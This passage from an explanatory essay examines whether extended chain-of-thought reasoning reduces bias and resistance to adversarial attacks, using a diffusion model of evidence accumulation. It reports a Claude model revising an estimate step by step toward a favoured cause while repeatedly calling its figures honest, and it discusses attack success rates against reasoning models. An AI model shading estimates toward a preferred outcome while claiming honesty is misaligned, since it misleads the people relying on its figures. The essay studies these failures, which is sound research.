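
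Some of the chains follow this pattern. When a good cause depended on an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 moved from 54 million spots to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its figures as honest. The estimates of Claude Opus 4.7 also moved further towards the favoured side, on average, as its reasoning went on.

Betley and colleagues also report that Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. This is better evidence that reasoning can help, because the researchers chose the setting independently of the model's first estimate. The two findings are compatible, since a longer chain may include both more careful calculation and more chances to revise an unwelcome result, and the balance could differ between models.

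The evidence on attackers is older than the models now in use. Zaremba and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Wu and colleagues tested open models available by mid-2025. The giraffe experiment includes models from 2026, but it uses a note about a donation, which is a much weaker challenge than an attacker who adapts to each failure. Attack success fell towards zero on clear arithmetic tasks in o1-preview and o1-mini, and this may or may not hold for their successors. A single attack success rate in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's safety tests, cannot show whether it does. That requires testing the same model against the same attackers at several levels of effort.

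### Does the diffusion model describe this?

A critic can object that a chain of thought is not a diffusion process. The chain receives no new evidence, and its errors are not independent, because each step depends on the earlier ones. A wrong number in the third line can spoil every later line, unless the model goes back and checks.

Progress can also be sudden. Someone looking for the factors of 391 learns little from trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, then finds both factors on trying 17. Neither the square-root rule nor steady movement towards a bound describes this kind of improvement.

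Some of the results contradict the assumption of constant drift. Under constant drift, if the evidence at first favours the wrong answer, more time makes errors more common. But an AI model that first judges a sequence by its last few letters can start out wrong and become right once it has counted every letter. In the arithmetic attacks, the attack success rate could rise with a little reasoning and fall with more, which constant drift cannot produce. The earlier formulas therefore cannot predict how many reasoning tokens a model needs to overcome an attack.

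The description works better when evidence arrives in stages. Guiomar and colleagues fitted an accumulation model to the choices of people and language models in the button game. The model's memory setting ranges from forgetting early results, through weighting all results equally, to relying too heavily on early ones. The fitted model reproduced the behaviour of both groups, and extended reasoning moved the language models' settings closer to those of people. This result describes how both groups combined results over successive presses, but it does not show that the steps within a single chain of thought add up in the same way.

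Whether or not reasoning works like diffusion, further steps cannot recover information that the input, or an earlier part of the model, has already lost. An outside standard is also still needed, because a chain that correctly applies a faulty rule gives no sign of the fault. Confidence is still a poor guide to bias, since the letter-counting models became more confident and less accurate over ten games.

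The condition that the signal must exceed the push still applies to a chain of thought, but in a modified form. The strength of the first impression matters less than which answer the completed computation supports. An initial leaning towards B can disappear if counting every letter supports A. But if the completed computation supports the attacker's answer, because the rule permits it or the model has misread the picture, more steps will tend to confirm that answer.

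When an error persists at the highest effort, an experimenter cannot immediately tell which case applies, because the model may have needed more steps. Changing another part of the system can help distinguish the cases. In the weevil example, extra reasoning started to help after the researchers retrained only the image-processing stage.
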